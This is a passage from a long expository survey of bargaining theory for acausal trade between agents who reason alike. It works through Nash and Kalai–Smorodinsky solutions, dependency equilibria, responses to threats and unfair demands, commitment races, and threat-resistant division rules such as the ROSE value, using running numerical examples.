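He compares the Nash bargaining solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose three agents divide a surplus of 1, and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives their shared goal half the surplus, as if they were one agent, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds.

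Treutlein also found that academic searches consistently return more than ten times as many papers for Nash's solution as for its rival. He admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. He also says that going from "these axioms convince me" to "they will convince similar agents" is a judgement about psychology that no theorem supports. The Nash solution is therefore a reasonable guess about what someone with a similar education would choose, but a much less reliable guess about what an alien would choose.

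#### An argument from markets

The same formula follows if acausal trade works like ordinary trade. Suppose an exchange rate converts Ann's payoff into units of Bo's. At that rate, a balanced trade should give both sides gains of equal value, and no other feasible trade should have a higher total value. Only the Nash solution meets both conditions.

Let x and y be Ann's and Bo's gains. For these to be worth the same, the price must be y/x, which makes their total value 2y. If no other feasible pair of gains (x′, y′) is worth more, then (y/x)x′ + y′ is at most 2y. Dividing by y gives

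x′/x + y′/y ≤ 2

Two non-negative numbers that add up to no more than 2 have a product of at most 1, so x′y′ can't exceed xy, and the balanced trade has the largest product of gains. Conversely, the Nash solution meets both conditions, because rescaling the gains to put it at (1, 1) leaves no feasible pair that adds up to more than 2, as in the usual proof of Nash's theorem. In the example, weighting Ann's gains by one third makes her gain of 4 count as 1⅓, the same as Bo's, and no other trade has a weighted total above 2⅔.

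Interpreting the Nash solution as a price makes it look less arbitrary, because traders already understand prices. But buyers and sellers in a market find the price by making and refusing offers, whereas here each agent has to work it out alone. The argument also measures gains relative to a "no trade" outcome without specifying what that outcome is. It could be a Nash equilibrium, but a game may have several. It could also be the payoffs that each side could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, but that would make the calculation about blackmail.

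### Beliefs that make cooperation rational

Nash equilibrium assesses each agent's choice while holding the others' choices fixed, so it cannot describe agents who treat their own choices as evidence about what the others will choose. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines an equilibrium for such agents. A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of the agents' choices, such that no agent ever makes a choice when a different one would give it a higher expected payoff. Each agent calculates the expected payoff of a choice using how likely the others' choices are, given that it makes that choice.

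Suppose Ann and Bo can again each spend only 1, and both believe there is a 99% chance that they both help and a 1% chance that neither does. Ann can then be sure that Bo helps if she does and doesn't if she doesn't, so she expects 2 from helping and 0 from not helping. She therefore helps, and so does he. The result is the same with 0.1% or 0.01% in place of 1%. Spohn's definition uses a sequence of such probabilities that shrink towards zero, so certain mutual help counts as a dependency equilibrium. Without that sequence, Ann's expectation if she didn't help would be undefined, because she would be conditioning on an event with probability zero.

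Other beliefs also form a dependency equilibrium. Suppose there is a one-third chance that both help, a one-third chance that neither does, a one-sixth chance that only Ann does, and a one-sixth chance that only Bo does. Bo then helps with probability two thirds if Ann helps and one third if she doesn't. Because these probabilities differ by exactly one third, Ann expects a payoff of 1 from either choice and is indifferent between them. Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

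In a dependency equilibrium, a player's considering a departure from the plan changes what they expect the others to do. Players' choices may also depend on each other in the better-known correlated equilibrium, but a player considering a departure assumes that the others will still follow the plan.

Treutlein extends Spohn's definition to agents who are unsure of each other's values and who choose from a continuous range of actions. He proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium if the disagreement point has each agent serving its own values. For the proof, he chooses beliefs under which Ann expects everyone else to follow the Nash solution if she does, and to serve only their own values if she departs from it in any way. She gets more from the Nash solution than she would expect to get by departing from it, so she follows it.

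Nobody in Treutlein's model reacts to anything. Ann's departure is only unfavorable evidence about how agents like her behave. This differs from the threat of punishment that supports agreements in repeated games, though the two may look alike.

The same proof works for every agreement that leaves each agent at least as well off as no cooperation. In the example with a richer Bo, it covers every value of b from one third to 2. Treutlein acknowledges that the concept does little to narrow down what the agents should believe. The theorem therefore shows that the Nash solution is compatible with evidential reasoning, but gives no reason to prefer it to the other rules in the table. *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a later paper, shows that some simple procedures for revising beliefs step by step can bring players to a common dependency equilibrium.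 This begins to explain where shared beliefs might come from, at least for players who can use the same procedure.

### How doubt reduces the gains

Ann may doubt that anyone like Bo exists. If she is certain that he would match her choice but thinks there is only a 30% chance that he exists, she loses 1 by helping and gains an average of 0.9 from his help.

When agents can choose how much to help, doubt about each other's existence makes help both less likely and smaller, which Armstrong calls the double decrease. In his example, an agent who has already given x units lowers its own payoff at a rate of x per further unit given. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1 unit and loses ½ by doing so, for a net gain of ½. If each thinks the other exists with probability e, each gives only e units and loses e²/2. Each then receives e units with probability e, for an average net gain of e²/2.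 At a probability of one in ten, the gain is a hundredth of what it would be under certainty.

Treutlein finds that the size of this effect depends on how fast returns diminish. In his model, agents have one of two sets of values and can divide their resources between them. With square-root returns, an agent needs four times the resources to double its payoff. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount. His formulas give these gains over serving only one's own values, using a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

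| Chance that another agent has the other values | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The logarithmic case comes from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that reaching a deal matters far more than one's share of it. In both columns, the agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned about themselves. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis break down entirely.

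Armstrong came to think that the main obstacles to acausal trade were practical. Agents may be so unusual that nobody can guess which ones exist. Their values may not combine well, and their decision procedures or ideas of fairness may be incompatible. Designers may have deliberately built many of them not to trade this way. He also warns that traders' partners exist only in their heads, where bias can easily creep in. But he allows that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

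*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the case for evidential cooperation in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. People would need to know what their distant counterparts value, how common each set of values is, and which actions would serve them. This objection is hard to answer when the agents are human. Ann, for example, would not know that Bo likes old buildings if they had never been neighbours.

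### Groups that do better alone

With three or more agents, some may prefer an agreement that leaves others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, Ann, Bo and a third agent, Cleo, each get 3 if they all serve only their own values. Ann and Bo can do a lot for Cleo, but she can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives Ann and Bo 4.33 each and Cleo 5.67. If Ann and Bo cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each, so they have a reason to leave Cleo out. They could do this without meeting, since each could decide to take only the other's values into account.

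In a more troubling example, if all three serve their own values, Ann and Bo get 5 each and Cleo gets 15, because much of what Ann and Bo do for themselves happens to benefit her. Ann and Bo can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but Cleo then gets only 5. Cleo would refuse any agreement that gave her less than 15, and Ann and Bo would refuse any that gave them less than 8 each, but no possible agreement meets both demands.

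Treutlein concludes that "everyone serves their own values" may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests setting each agent's disagreement payoff to the most it could get if the others formed the efficient compromises that were worst for it, without any of them trying to do harm. All three would then start from 5. This removes the conflict, because everyone could accept an agreement that gives Ann and Bo 8 each and Cleo 5.

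He also proves that when payoffs are sums of separate contributions, an agreement that is stable in this sense always exists. But the Nash solution from the new starting point may not be stable. In this example it gives Ann and Bo 7 each and Cleo 11, though Ann and Bo could get 8 each without her.

### Threats between agents who never meet

With only two agents, a natural disagreement point is for each to serve its own values. Treutlein shows that agents who reason from evidence would also do this if their choices were independent. But Ann could also act against Bo's values, and he could act against hers. Suppose Ann can wreck the old buildings near her, which lowers her payoff by 1 and Bo's by 4. Bo can drive away the songbirds near him, which lowers his payoff by 1 and Ann's by 2. Nash's threat game would then put the disagreement point at −3 for Ann and −5 for Bo.

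Even if both counted these threats, the agreement might not change. When each can spend only 1, the Nash solution is still for both to spend it all. The agreement could favour Ann more only if she helped less, and Bo would lose 3 for every 1 she saved. If Bo can spend up to 2, the threats raise the amount he has to spend from 1⅔ to the full 2.

It is much less clear that such threats could work. Bo cannot hear Ann's threat, and she cannot see whether he gave in. If their only connection is that they reason alike, then Ann's decision to harm Bo is evidence that he is harming her too. If she does harm, she loses 1 for certain and is more likely to lose another 2. This similarity gives her a further reason to leave his buildings alone.

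Her threat could influence Bo only if what she did depended on what he would do. She would have to model his reasoning and do harm if her model showed him refusing to help, and he would have to understand her well enough to expect this. Treutlein doubts that there is a sharp line between judging what a similar agent would do and simulating it, so he doesn't rule such threats out. He proves that the Nash solution based on threats is also a dependency equilibrium, which means that evidential reasoning alone does not exclude an agreement reached by coercion. In one of his examples, a player gets 2.5 under this solution but would have had 3 if both had simply served their own values.

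Treutlein still expects threats to matter less here than in ordinary bargaining. People cannot credibly commit to carrying them out, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to them. Ann's position is also weak because she would have to give up 1 to wreck buildings over a refusal she had only inferred, and there would be no later dealings in which Bo could learn that she had done it.

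## Responding to unfair demands and threats

Treutlein's view that rational agents should refuse to give in to threats needs an argument, because once someone has made a threat, giving in is often the better choice. If Ann has committed to harming Bo unless he accepts a payoff of 3.5, he gets −2 by refusing. Refusing makes sense only if Ann could have foreseen it, because then she had a reason not to threaten him.

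Bo thinks the fair split gives him and his neighbour Ann 5 each. If the talks fail, each leaves the other alone and gets 2, unless Ann has threatened harm. We assume for now that Ann can foresee Bo's response, by reading his program or by predicting him well.

### Refusing outright

Bo's simplest policy is never to sign under threat. If Ann threatens him anyway, she gets 1 by carrying out the threat or 2 by not carrying it out, whereas an even offer would get her 5. If she knows this and cares only about her own payoff, she makes the even offer, and Bo never has to refuse anything.

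The policy helps Bo only by changing what Ann does, so its value depends on how many people respond to it. Suppose he deals with many neighbours like Ann, and a fraction u of them threaten him whatever his policy is and carry out their threats. The rest threaten only when they gain by it. If he always gives in, they all threaten him and he gets 3.5 each time. If he always refuses, he averages 5 × (1 − u) − 2 × u, or 5 − 7u, which is better only if u is below about 21%. If the stubborn neighbours were only bluffing, he would get 2 from each of them instead of −2, and refusing would be better for any u below 50%.

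Like Schelling's insurance company, Ann may carry out a threat to protect her reputation after someone refuses her demand, although according to *Factors of extortion scenarios* this probably hurts the threatener's reputation in most cases. If Ann threatens Bo and then harms him, she gets 1 instead of 5. Each other neighbour who hears about it and gives in brings her 1.5 more than an even split would, so three of them would make up for her loss. Bo also has to consider the neighbours, because giving in to Ann encourages others to threaten him.

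Outright refusal also works badly when two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If Ann thinks her fair share is 5.01 and Bo refuses to give her more than 5, they lose a surplus of 6 over a difference of 0.01. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* makes this point about a game in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses.

People can also use refusal to extort, as Ann did when Bo could read her program and it signed only if she got 9. Refusing anything below 9 differs from refusing anything below 5 only in the figure, so Bo needs some standard of fairness to tell him which demands to refuse. (Refusing an unfair offer can even look like a threat itself, as the writer of *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?* (2026) complained.)

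### Accepting some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a less destructive policy, in which Bo accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that Ann would have done better to ask for her fair share. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) develops this into a general response to ultimatums and threats.

Suppose Ann demands 6 and threatens no harm. If Bo accepts with probability p, Ann expects 6p + 2(1 − p). This must not exceed the 5 she would get from an even offer, so p can be at most 0.75. Bo accepts with a probability slightly below that, so Ann does slightly worse than if she had made the even offer. At p = 0.75, Ann expects 5 and Bo expects 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

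In general, let x be Ann's demand, f the share that Bo considers fair for her, and d her payoff without a deal. Bo's probability of accepting must then be below

(f − d) ÷ (x − d)

| Ann demands | Bo accepts with a probability just below | Ann expects | Bo expects | Bo would get by giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 86% | 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 75% | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 60% | 5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 2 |

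The last two columns show how much Bo loses when the policy fails to deter Ann. Once she has demanded 6, he gets 0.5 less under the policy than he would by giving in, but 1.5 more than he would by refusing outright. He can therefore sustain the policy even when many people ignore it.

Arbital gives a formula for the ultimatum game that makes the proposer's expected payoff fall gradually as her offer gets worse. The responder accepts $4 out of $10 about 83% of the time, so the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. One of Samin's readers proposed a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered, or 40% for an offer of $4. Samin agreed that nobody could exploit this rule but said that it rejects many more offers than necessary.

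The method also works against threats of harm. If Ann demands 6.5 and is certain to harm Bo when he refuses, a refusal leaves her with 1. Bo can therefore accept with a probability of up to 73%, which gives him an expected payoff of 2. That is less than the 3.5 he would get by giving in, but much better than the −2 he would get by refusing outright. In the population of neighbours described earlier, this policy beats giving in as long as fewer than half of them are stubborn, while outright refusal beats giving in only if fewer than 21% are.

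Bo has to accept less often if Ann may be bluffing. A bluffer gets 2 after a refusal instead of 1, so refusal hurts her less, and he can accept with a probability of at most 67%. He therefore needs to know what she gets without a deal, and if he is unsure, he should assume the highest plausible figure. Samin advises that someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should not give in at all.

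#### People who always give in

In experiments, people are much harsher than this policy requires. Arbital reports these figures for the ultimatum game:

| Offer | People accept | The policy would accept just under | Proposer's average from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 |

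There may be a good reason for the harshness. Ann often can't tell what policy a particular neighbour follows, and some neighbours accept almost any demand. Demanding 6 from someone who accepts just under 75% of the time barely lowers her expected payoff, while each neighbour who always gives in brings her an extra 1. So if Bo accepts as often as the formula allows, even a few neighbours who always give in make it worthwhile for Ann to demand 6 from everybody.

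To prevent this, the others have to refuse more often. If 20% of the neighbours always give in, the rest can accept a demand for 6 at most 69% of the time. If half always give in, the limit falls to 50%. Once more than three quarters always give in, the others cannot deter the demand even by refusing every time. The policy therefore works best when Ann can read Bo himself, or when he has a reputation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that someone who refuses a $4 offer 17% of the time could become known for being rational, whereas economists might see only useful irrationality.

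#### Offers after a refusal

The calculation also assumes that a refusal ends the talks. Suppose Ann demands 6, and offers an even split of 5 each if Bo refuses. If he accepts the demand 75% of the time and otherwise takes the even split, she averages 5.75. Any chance that he accepts the demand makes it worthwhile, because if he refuses, she still gets the 5 she would have got by asking for it at the start.

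Samin suggested that Bo should always reject early offers, explain his policy, make counteroffers, and randomize his response only to the other side's final offer. A reader objected that people sometimes have honest reasons to improve a final offer. For example, Ann may try her alternative, find it worse than she expected, and come back. If Bo refuses to reopen the talks, they miss out on a good agreement, but if he agrees, other people can pretend to have learned something new. Nobody in the discussion found a rule that handles both cases.

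### When both sides think they are being fair

Ann may demand 6 because she considers it fair. She could cite Nash's threat game, which gives her 6 because it takes into account how much each neighbour can harm the other. Bo thinks the power to harm should not count. If each accepts only the contract they consider fair, as the programs with incompatible contracts did earlier, they lose the whole surplus.

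Ann and Bo lose less with randomised acceptance. If Ann proposes 6 for herself and 4 for Bo, he accepts about 75% of the time, so she expects 5 and he expects 3.5. If Bo proposes 5 each, Ann thinks his fair share is only 4, so she accepts about two thirds of the time and each expects 4. In both cases, the proposer expects roughly what the other person considers the proposer's fair share, so neither can gain by exaggerating.

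Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had already proposed a principle that can do better than this. An agent should accept less than what it considers its fair share only if the other side also gets less than what the agent considers fair. In his example, two players get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they fail to agree. A player who thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives them 11 and the other player 13, since accepting it would reward the other player for a skewed idea of fairness. But they can accept 10 for themselves and 11 for the other player, who would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

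Bo could apply this by telling Ann that for every 1 he falls short of 5, she must fall short of 5 by at least 0.1. Ann could set the same kind of condition, using 6 for herself and 4 for Bo. The best outcome that meets both conditions gives her about 4.89 and him about 3.89, a total of 8.78 instead of 10.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side exactly what the other considers fair for it. Ann would get 5 and Bo 4, and the remaining 1 would be wasted. If they can't waste money directly, they could sign a contract for 5.6 and 4.4 and roll a ten-sided die to cancel it one time in ten, which gives about the same averages.

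Armstrong's version wastes less, but under it Bo's standard affects only Ann's payoff. He loses nothing by setting it low, so even slight spite would lead him to do so. He could also threaten to lower it unless she changed hers. With a penalty of 0.1, lowering Ann's payoff by 1 would also lower his own by 0.1. One reader concluded that a small penalty is worth having whenever the two sides don't fully trust each other's way of deciding.

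According to Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested randomised acceptance in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto optimal while giving the other side no reason to lie about what it wants. Yudkowsky kept the protection against lying and tried to give up as little efficiency as possible.

### Nonexploited bargaining

Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned Yudkowsky's principle into a theorem. Each player chooses a probability for each of its actions, and an outcome is the combination of everyone's choices. Each player has a fair set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, though it may be happy to exploit others in them.

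To define its fair set, a player must list, for every outcome, which of its own choices it would consider acceptable there. The fair set consists of the outcomes where the player's actual choice is on the list. Each list must contain at least one choice, and if it contains two, it must also contain every mixture of them. If a series of outcomes approaches a limit, and an acceptable choice for each of them also approaches a limit, the limiting choice must be acceptable in the limiting outcome. It follows that whatever the others do, a player always has some response that leaves it unexploited.

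The procedure takes the outcomes that lie in every player's fair set, and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them. Garrabrant proves that there is always such an outcome:

1. Combine the players' lists into a single rule, which takes any outcome to the set of outcomes where everyone makes a choice that was acceptable there.
2. This rule meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so at least one outcome belongs to the set that the rule assigns to it. In that outcome, everyone's choice is on their own list, so it lies in every fair set.
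3. The outcomes with this property form a closed and bounded set. Keep the ones that are best for the first player, then the ones among those that are best for the second, and so on. No outcome in the set can improve on what remains for one player without making another worse off.

Garrabrant's examples use the same payoffs as the helping game, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the outcomes in both fair sets are those where they help equally often. The best of these, where both always help, gives each player 1.

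In another example, each player thinks it should help only 90% of the time while the other always helps, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 if the other's payoff falls 0.1 below 0.8 for every 1 that it loses itself. In the best outcome that both accept, each helps about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Because both claimed a little too much, they lose nearly a quarter of the possible gains.

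The players can lose all the gains from a deal. Suppose each player is willing to help at most 80% as often as the other does. Both fair sets meet Garrabrant's condition, but the only outcome in both sets is that neither player ever helps. The theorem guarantees that an outcome acceptable to everyone exists, but that outcome may be no better than having no deal.

The procedure does not protect players from their own generosity either. If one player always helps and considers every outcome in which it helps fair, the other can help always, never or only sometimes. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and Garrabrant leaves the choice among them open. He also sees no obvious way to replace the sharp line between fair and unfair with degrees of fairness.

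### Demanders who take no notice

All these policies deter Ann only if she takes them into account when choosing her demand. Samin considers an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, like a stone with a threat written on it. He thinks Bo should treat this opponent as he would treat anyone else making the same demand. If Bo gave in to such opponents, people would have a reason to fix their own behaviour before meeting him.

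Some readers found this hard to reconcile with how people treat real stones. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder, and nobody thinks she should sometimes hit it on principle. But if she swerves only for boulders, agents have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin replied that she should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody made to influence her. Arbital similarly distinguishes a robot designed to insist on $9 from a field that yields a disappointing amount of grain.

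This is a good answer when Bo can tell where the demand came from. For example, if Ann sends an employee who has no authority to negotiate, Bo can treat the demand as Ann's. It helps much less if Ann can hide where the demand came from.

Samin's defence also applies if Ann committed to her demand first. Bo accepts 6 with the same probability no matter when or how she arrived at it, so if she foresaw this, she gained nothing by committing early. But she may have committed without considering his policy, perhaps because she thinks most people give in. In that case the policy can't influence her demand, and Bo only loses by sometimes refusing it.

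DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this case is more serious than defenders of such policies admit. Bo refuses to let his standard depend on Ann's demand, because otherwise she could exploit him. Ann can reason the same way about her demand. If she believes that many people give in to anyone who won't budge, she has an incentive not to budge and not to look at what Bo has decided. They can end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to commit before the other's choice can affect their own.

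According to DiGiovanni, committing to fair demands solves the problem only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that Ann will make the best reply to Bo's policy, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume this when Bo is not making the best reply to hers. The second is that virtually every agent capable of bargaining for high stakes will adopt the same policy.

He doubts that agents will converge in this way. Even if Ann and Bo follow the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or approximate their calculations differently. Which bargaining policies work also depends on the people one bargains with. If Ann has spent her life among people who give in and Bo among people who don't, both may have learned well and still reach incompatible policies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* likewise notes that strategies taken from different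 equilibria of a repeated game typically fail to cooperate with each other.

A reader replied that Ann might know from Bo's source code that he will reject a high demand, or might have learned that most agents accept only roughly fair demands. DiGiovanni agreed that both are important possibilities. But Bo might equally learn that Ann has committed to 6, and conclude that he should ask for 4. Insisting on 5 is also risky for anyone who expects to meet a few agents who have committed to 6.

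It might help if agents followed the policy they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about each other. DiGiovanni thinks this would prevent careless commitments, such as one made before thinking of an obvious compromise. Two agents could still each ignore the other's demand and gamble that the other will back down. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that each side could avoid the problem by not simulating the other until it had committed. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument.

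DiGiovanni also sees a problem with Yudkowsky's plan of accepting a series of outcomes that are worse for both sides. Suppose Ann is confident that Bo would settle for 4 because he fears a breakdown. If she agrees to the plan, he no longer has to fear a breakdown, so he may insist on 5. Ann therefore rejects the plan. Bo could promise to demand no more than he would have demanded without it, but she would find this hard to check because it concerns what he would have done in a situation that never arose.

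None of this shows that Bo should demand less than 5. DiGiovanni expects demanding policies to be uncommon, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating that as guaranteed. His argument is stronger here, since Arbital concedes that nobody has derived randomised acceptance from a formal decision theory. A researcher at his former organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, added that targets of threats have some advantages, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but was not convinced that these are strong enough.

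### Signs that a policy is failing

If Bo's policy deters people from making unfair demands, he should rarely have to reject one, so frequent breakdowns suggest that the policy isn't working. For example, if he rejects a quarter of demands for 6 and 10% of his negotiations break down, then about 40% of his neighbours are demanding 6.

He can learn more from those neighbours' average payoffs. If they exceed 5, he is accepting too often or has misjudged what the neighbours get without a deal. Suppose Ann can get 4 without a deal, not the 2 that Bo believes. If he accepts her demand 75% of the time, she averages 5.5, so he is not deterring her. But the Nash solution gives her 6 when the no-deal payoffs are 4 for her and 2 for him. Her demand was fair by that standard, and Bo has been refusing it a quarter of the time because he had the wrong figure.

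If Bo's figures are right and neighbours who know his policy still demand 6, they may sincerely think it fair. One sign would be that they accept 4 when they are in Bo's position. One of Samin's readers worried that real negotiations cover many issues at once, so ideas of fairness may differ so much that someone who never revises theirs does almost as badly as someone who always refuses. Samin answered that an adult dealing with strangers probably should not revise their idea of fairness in response to repeated rejection, and certainly not towards an unequal split. Bo loses 0.5 with each neighbour who sincerely thinks a split of 6 and 4 is fair if he keeps his standard, but changing it would give everyone else a reason to claim the same belief.

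## Choosing a division rule that depends less on threats

If Ann and Bo could agree on a standard of fairness before either made a threat, or ask an arbitrator to choose one, they might prefer a rule under which worse threats do not bring better shares.

### Rewards for worse threats

Diffractor's essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* objects that the coco value gives everyone a reason to keep inventing worse things to do to each other before they negotiate. Ann gets 6 under that rule. If she found a way to do 8 of harm to Bo instead of 4, with the same harm to herself, she would get 8 and Bo would get 2, although she would never use it. In general, if an option costs its owner nothing and the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid it, having that option is worth $500 to the owner.

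Inventing threats can be expensive too. Suppose either neighbour can pay 1 before the talks for equipment that adds 4 to the harm they could do. The equipment raises the buyer's share by 2, so both buy it. The effects on the division cancel out, and they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 4.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this kind of waste in a model where two parties claim the same land. Each divides its labour between guns and production. Guns improve a party's prospects in a fight but leave it with less to consume. The parties then divide the land by a rule they both knew beforehand. One rule, split-the-surplus, gives each the same gain over what it would expect from fighting. Another, equal sacrifice, has each give up the same amount from its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get if the other accepted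 no more than it would expect from fighting.

If the parties are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice, because guns affect the division less directly and so both buy fewer. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is second best for them, and split-the-surplus is the worst of the three. In simulations, Nash's solution behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the parties differ, equal sacrifice is still best for both when they are similar enough or the land matters enough to them, but no rule is best for both when they are very different or the stakes are low. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can do some good even in a world where everybody arms.

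But equal sacrifice would not help Ann and Bo, because its advantage comes from diminishing returns to land. With transferable utility, it gives the same answer as splitting the surplus equally. At the threat point of (−1, −3), Ann's ideal payoff is 13 and Bo's is 11, and giving up 7 each leaves them with 6 and 4. To reduce the effect of threats, they have to change which fallbacks count.

One of Diffractor's readers doubted that the coco value needed fixing. The reader argued that people dislike it partly out of empathy, which belongs in the payoffs. For example, if hurting Bo troubled Ann enough to lower her payoff by 3 instead of 1, the coco value would already be 5 and 5. The reader also argued that people dislike it because morality is itself the result of earlier bargains, which nobody wants to reopen. On this view, the coco value only describes each side's bargaining power. This is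 a reasonable defence of the coco value as a forecast, but a weaker one for people choosing a rule, because their choice affects how much power to harm each side will acquire.

### Fallbacks that form an equilibrium

Only the coco value satisfies all five of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, so any other rule breaks at least one. Diffractor rejects the axiom that losing an action never helps a player. The uniqueness proof uses this axiom to remove all of Ann's actions except her best threat. Bo might well pay Ann if she could only harm him, as he might pay to divert a flood, but that doesn't mean he should pay her when she could just as easily leave him alone.

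Diffractor's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives that car's driver another option but makes their position worse, because the opponent can now demand that they swerve some of the time.

Diffractor's first alternative requires the fallbacks to form an equilibrium of the no-deal game, meaning that each side's fallback maximizes its own no-deal payoff given the other's fallback. The two sides then split the surplus evenly. Ann and Bo would leave each other alone, so each would get 5, even if one had better equipment for harming the other. The hot-dog sellers would still divide their earnings $440 and $240, because competing at the beach was already an equilibrium.

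Diffractor prefers to allow correlated equilibria, in which each side acts on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither gains by ignoring it. They are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and agents who can carry out a joint agreement can plausibly carry out a joint fallback too. But a game may have many correlated equilibria. Suppose that, without a deal, Ann and Bo have to share a driveway with room for one car. If one insists on using it and the other gives way, the one who insists gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both insist they get nothing, and if both give way they get 2 each. Either neighbour can be the one who insists, so Ann's share of the 10 could be 6.5 or 3.5, or anything in between if they use a lottery. A fair coin would give them 5 each, but Diffractor knew of no general principle for choosing among the equilibria.

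The rule also fails if carrying out a threat doesn't lower the threatener's own payoff. Suppose harming Bo raised Ann's payoff by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1. Harming him would then be her equilibrium fallback, the disagreement point would be (2.5, −2), and Ann would get 7.25 and Bo 2.75. Under Nash's threat game, she would get only 6.75 and Bo 3.25, because Bo would threaten her in return. He can't do that under the equilibrium rule, since harming her would still lower his own payoff by 1.

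Ann's share also jumps from 5 to about 7 when harming Bo goes from costing her a cent to earning her a cent. A reader of the essay noticed that agents would therefore have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. Ann would gain 2.25 by learning to slightly enjoy harming Bo. She could also make harm her best fallback by leaving a deposit with an acquaintance, as in Schelling's method, and the rule would then give her 6.5. An arbitrator could ignore such deposits, but would have to find out about them first.

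The same reader questioned whether the rule suits agents that choose policies. Diffractor distrusts threats that nobody would want to carry out once the talks had failed. But an agent that chooses its whole policy beforehand may include such a threat because that policy gives it a higher payoff, and it would carry out the threat if the talks failed.

If the fallbacks are programs that can read each other, the rule does much less to limit the effect of threats. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the no-deal equilibria then include (1, −2), where only Ann does harm, and (0, 1), where only Bo does, so Ann's share could be anything from 4.5 to 6.5.

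Another suggestion was to use what actually happens when talks break down. This would ensure that the agreement improves on the real alternative, but two sides that always agree would never find out what that alternative is.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. Like the coco value, it gives each side half the largest total, plus or minus an adjustment. The adjustment is half the difference between what each side could extract from the other by moving first, whereas the coco value uses half the difference between the no-deal payoffs.

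Suppose a coin toss decides that Ann moves first. She commits to an action, and Bo would respond with whatever is best for himself. But she can pay him just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total instead. From any given action, she therefore keeps

(the largest total they can reach, given her action) − (the most Bo can get for himself, given her action)

Let e₁ be the highest value of this difference that Ann can reach by choosing her action, and let e₂ be the same for Bo. Once Ann has moved to secure e₁, there may still be a better pair of actions overall. Bo promises her e₁ if she joins him in it, and keeps the rest of the total, s − e₁. If he moves first, he gets e₂ and she gets s − e₂. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases:

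Ann: ½s + ½(e₁ − e₂)  Bo: ½s − ½(e₁ − e₂)

If the first mover randomises, the second mover sees the probabilities but not the result. Otherwise the rule would give some players too much. Suppose Ann and Bo each call heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bo if the calls match and loses 1 if they don't, but she can also pass and collect 0.5 from him. She can guarantee herself at most 0.5. If the second mover saw the actual call, Ann would get 0.5 by moving first and 1 by moving second, for an average of 0.75.

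To apply the rule to the original example, suppose each neighbour can sign a contract that names a division of the 10, and a signature without a match counts as leaving the other alone. If Ann signs a contract that gives her 8 and Bo 2, the largest total is 10 and Bo can't get more than 2 whether he signs or not, so she extracts 8. If she harms him, the largest total is −1 and the best he can do is −2, so she extracts only 1. The most either of them can extract is therefore 8, and each gets 5.

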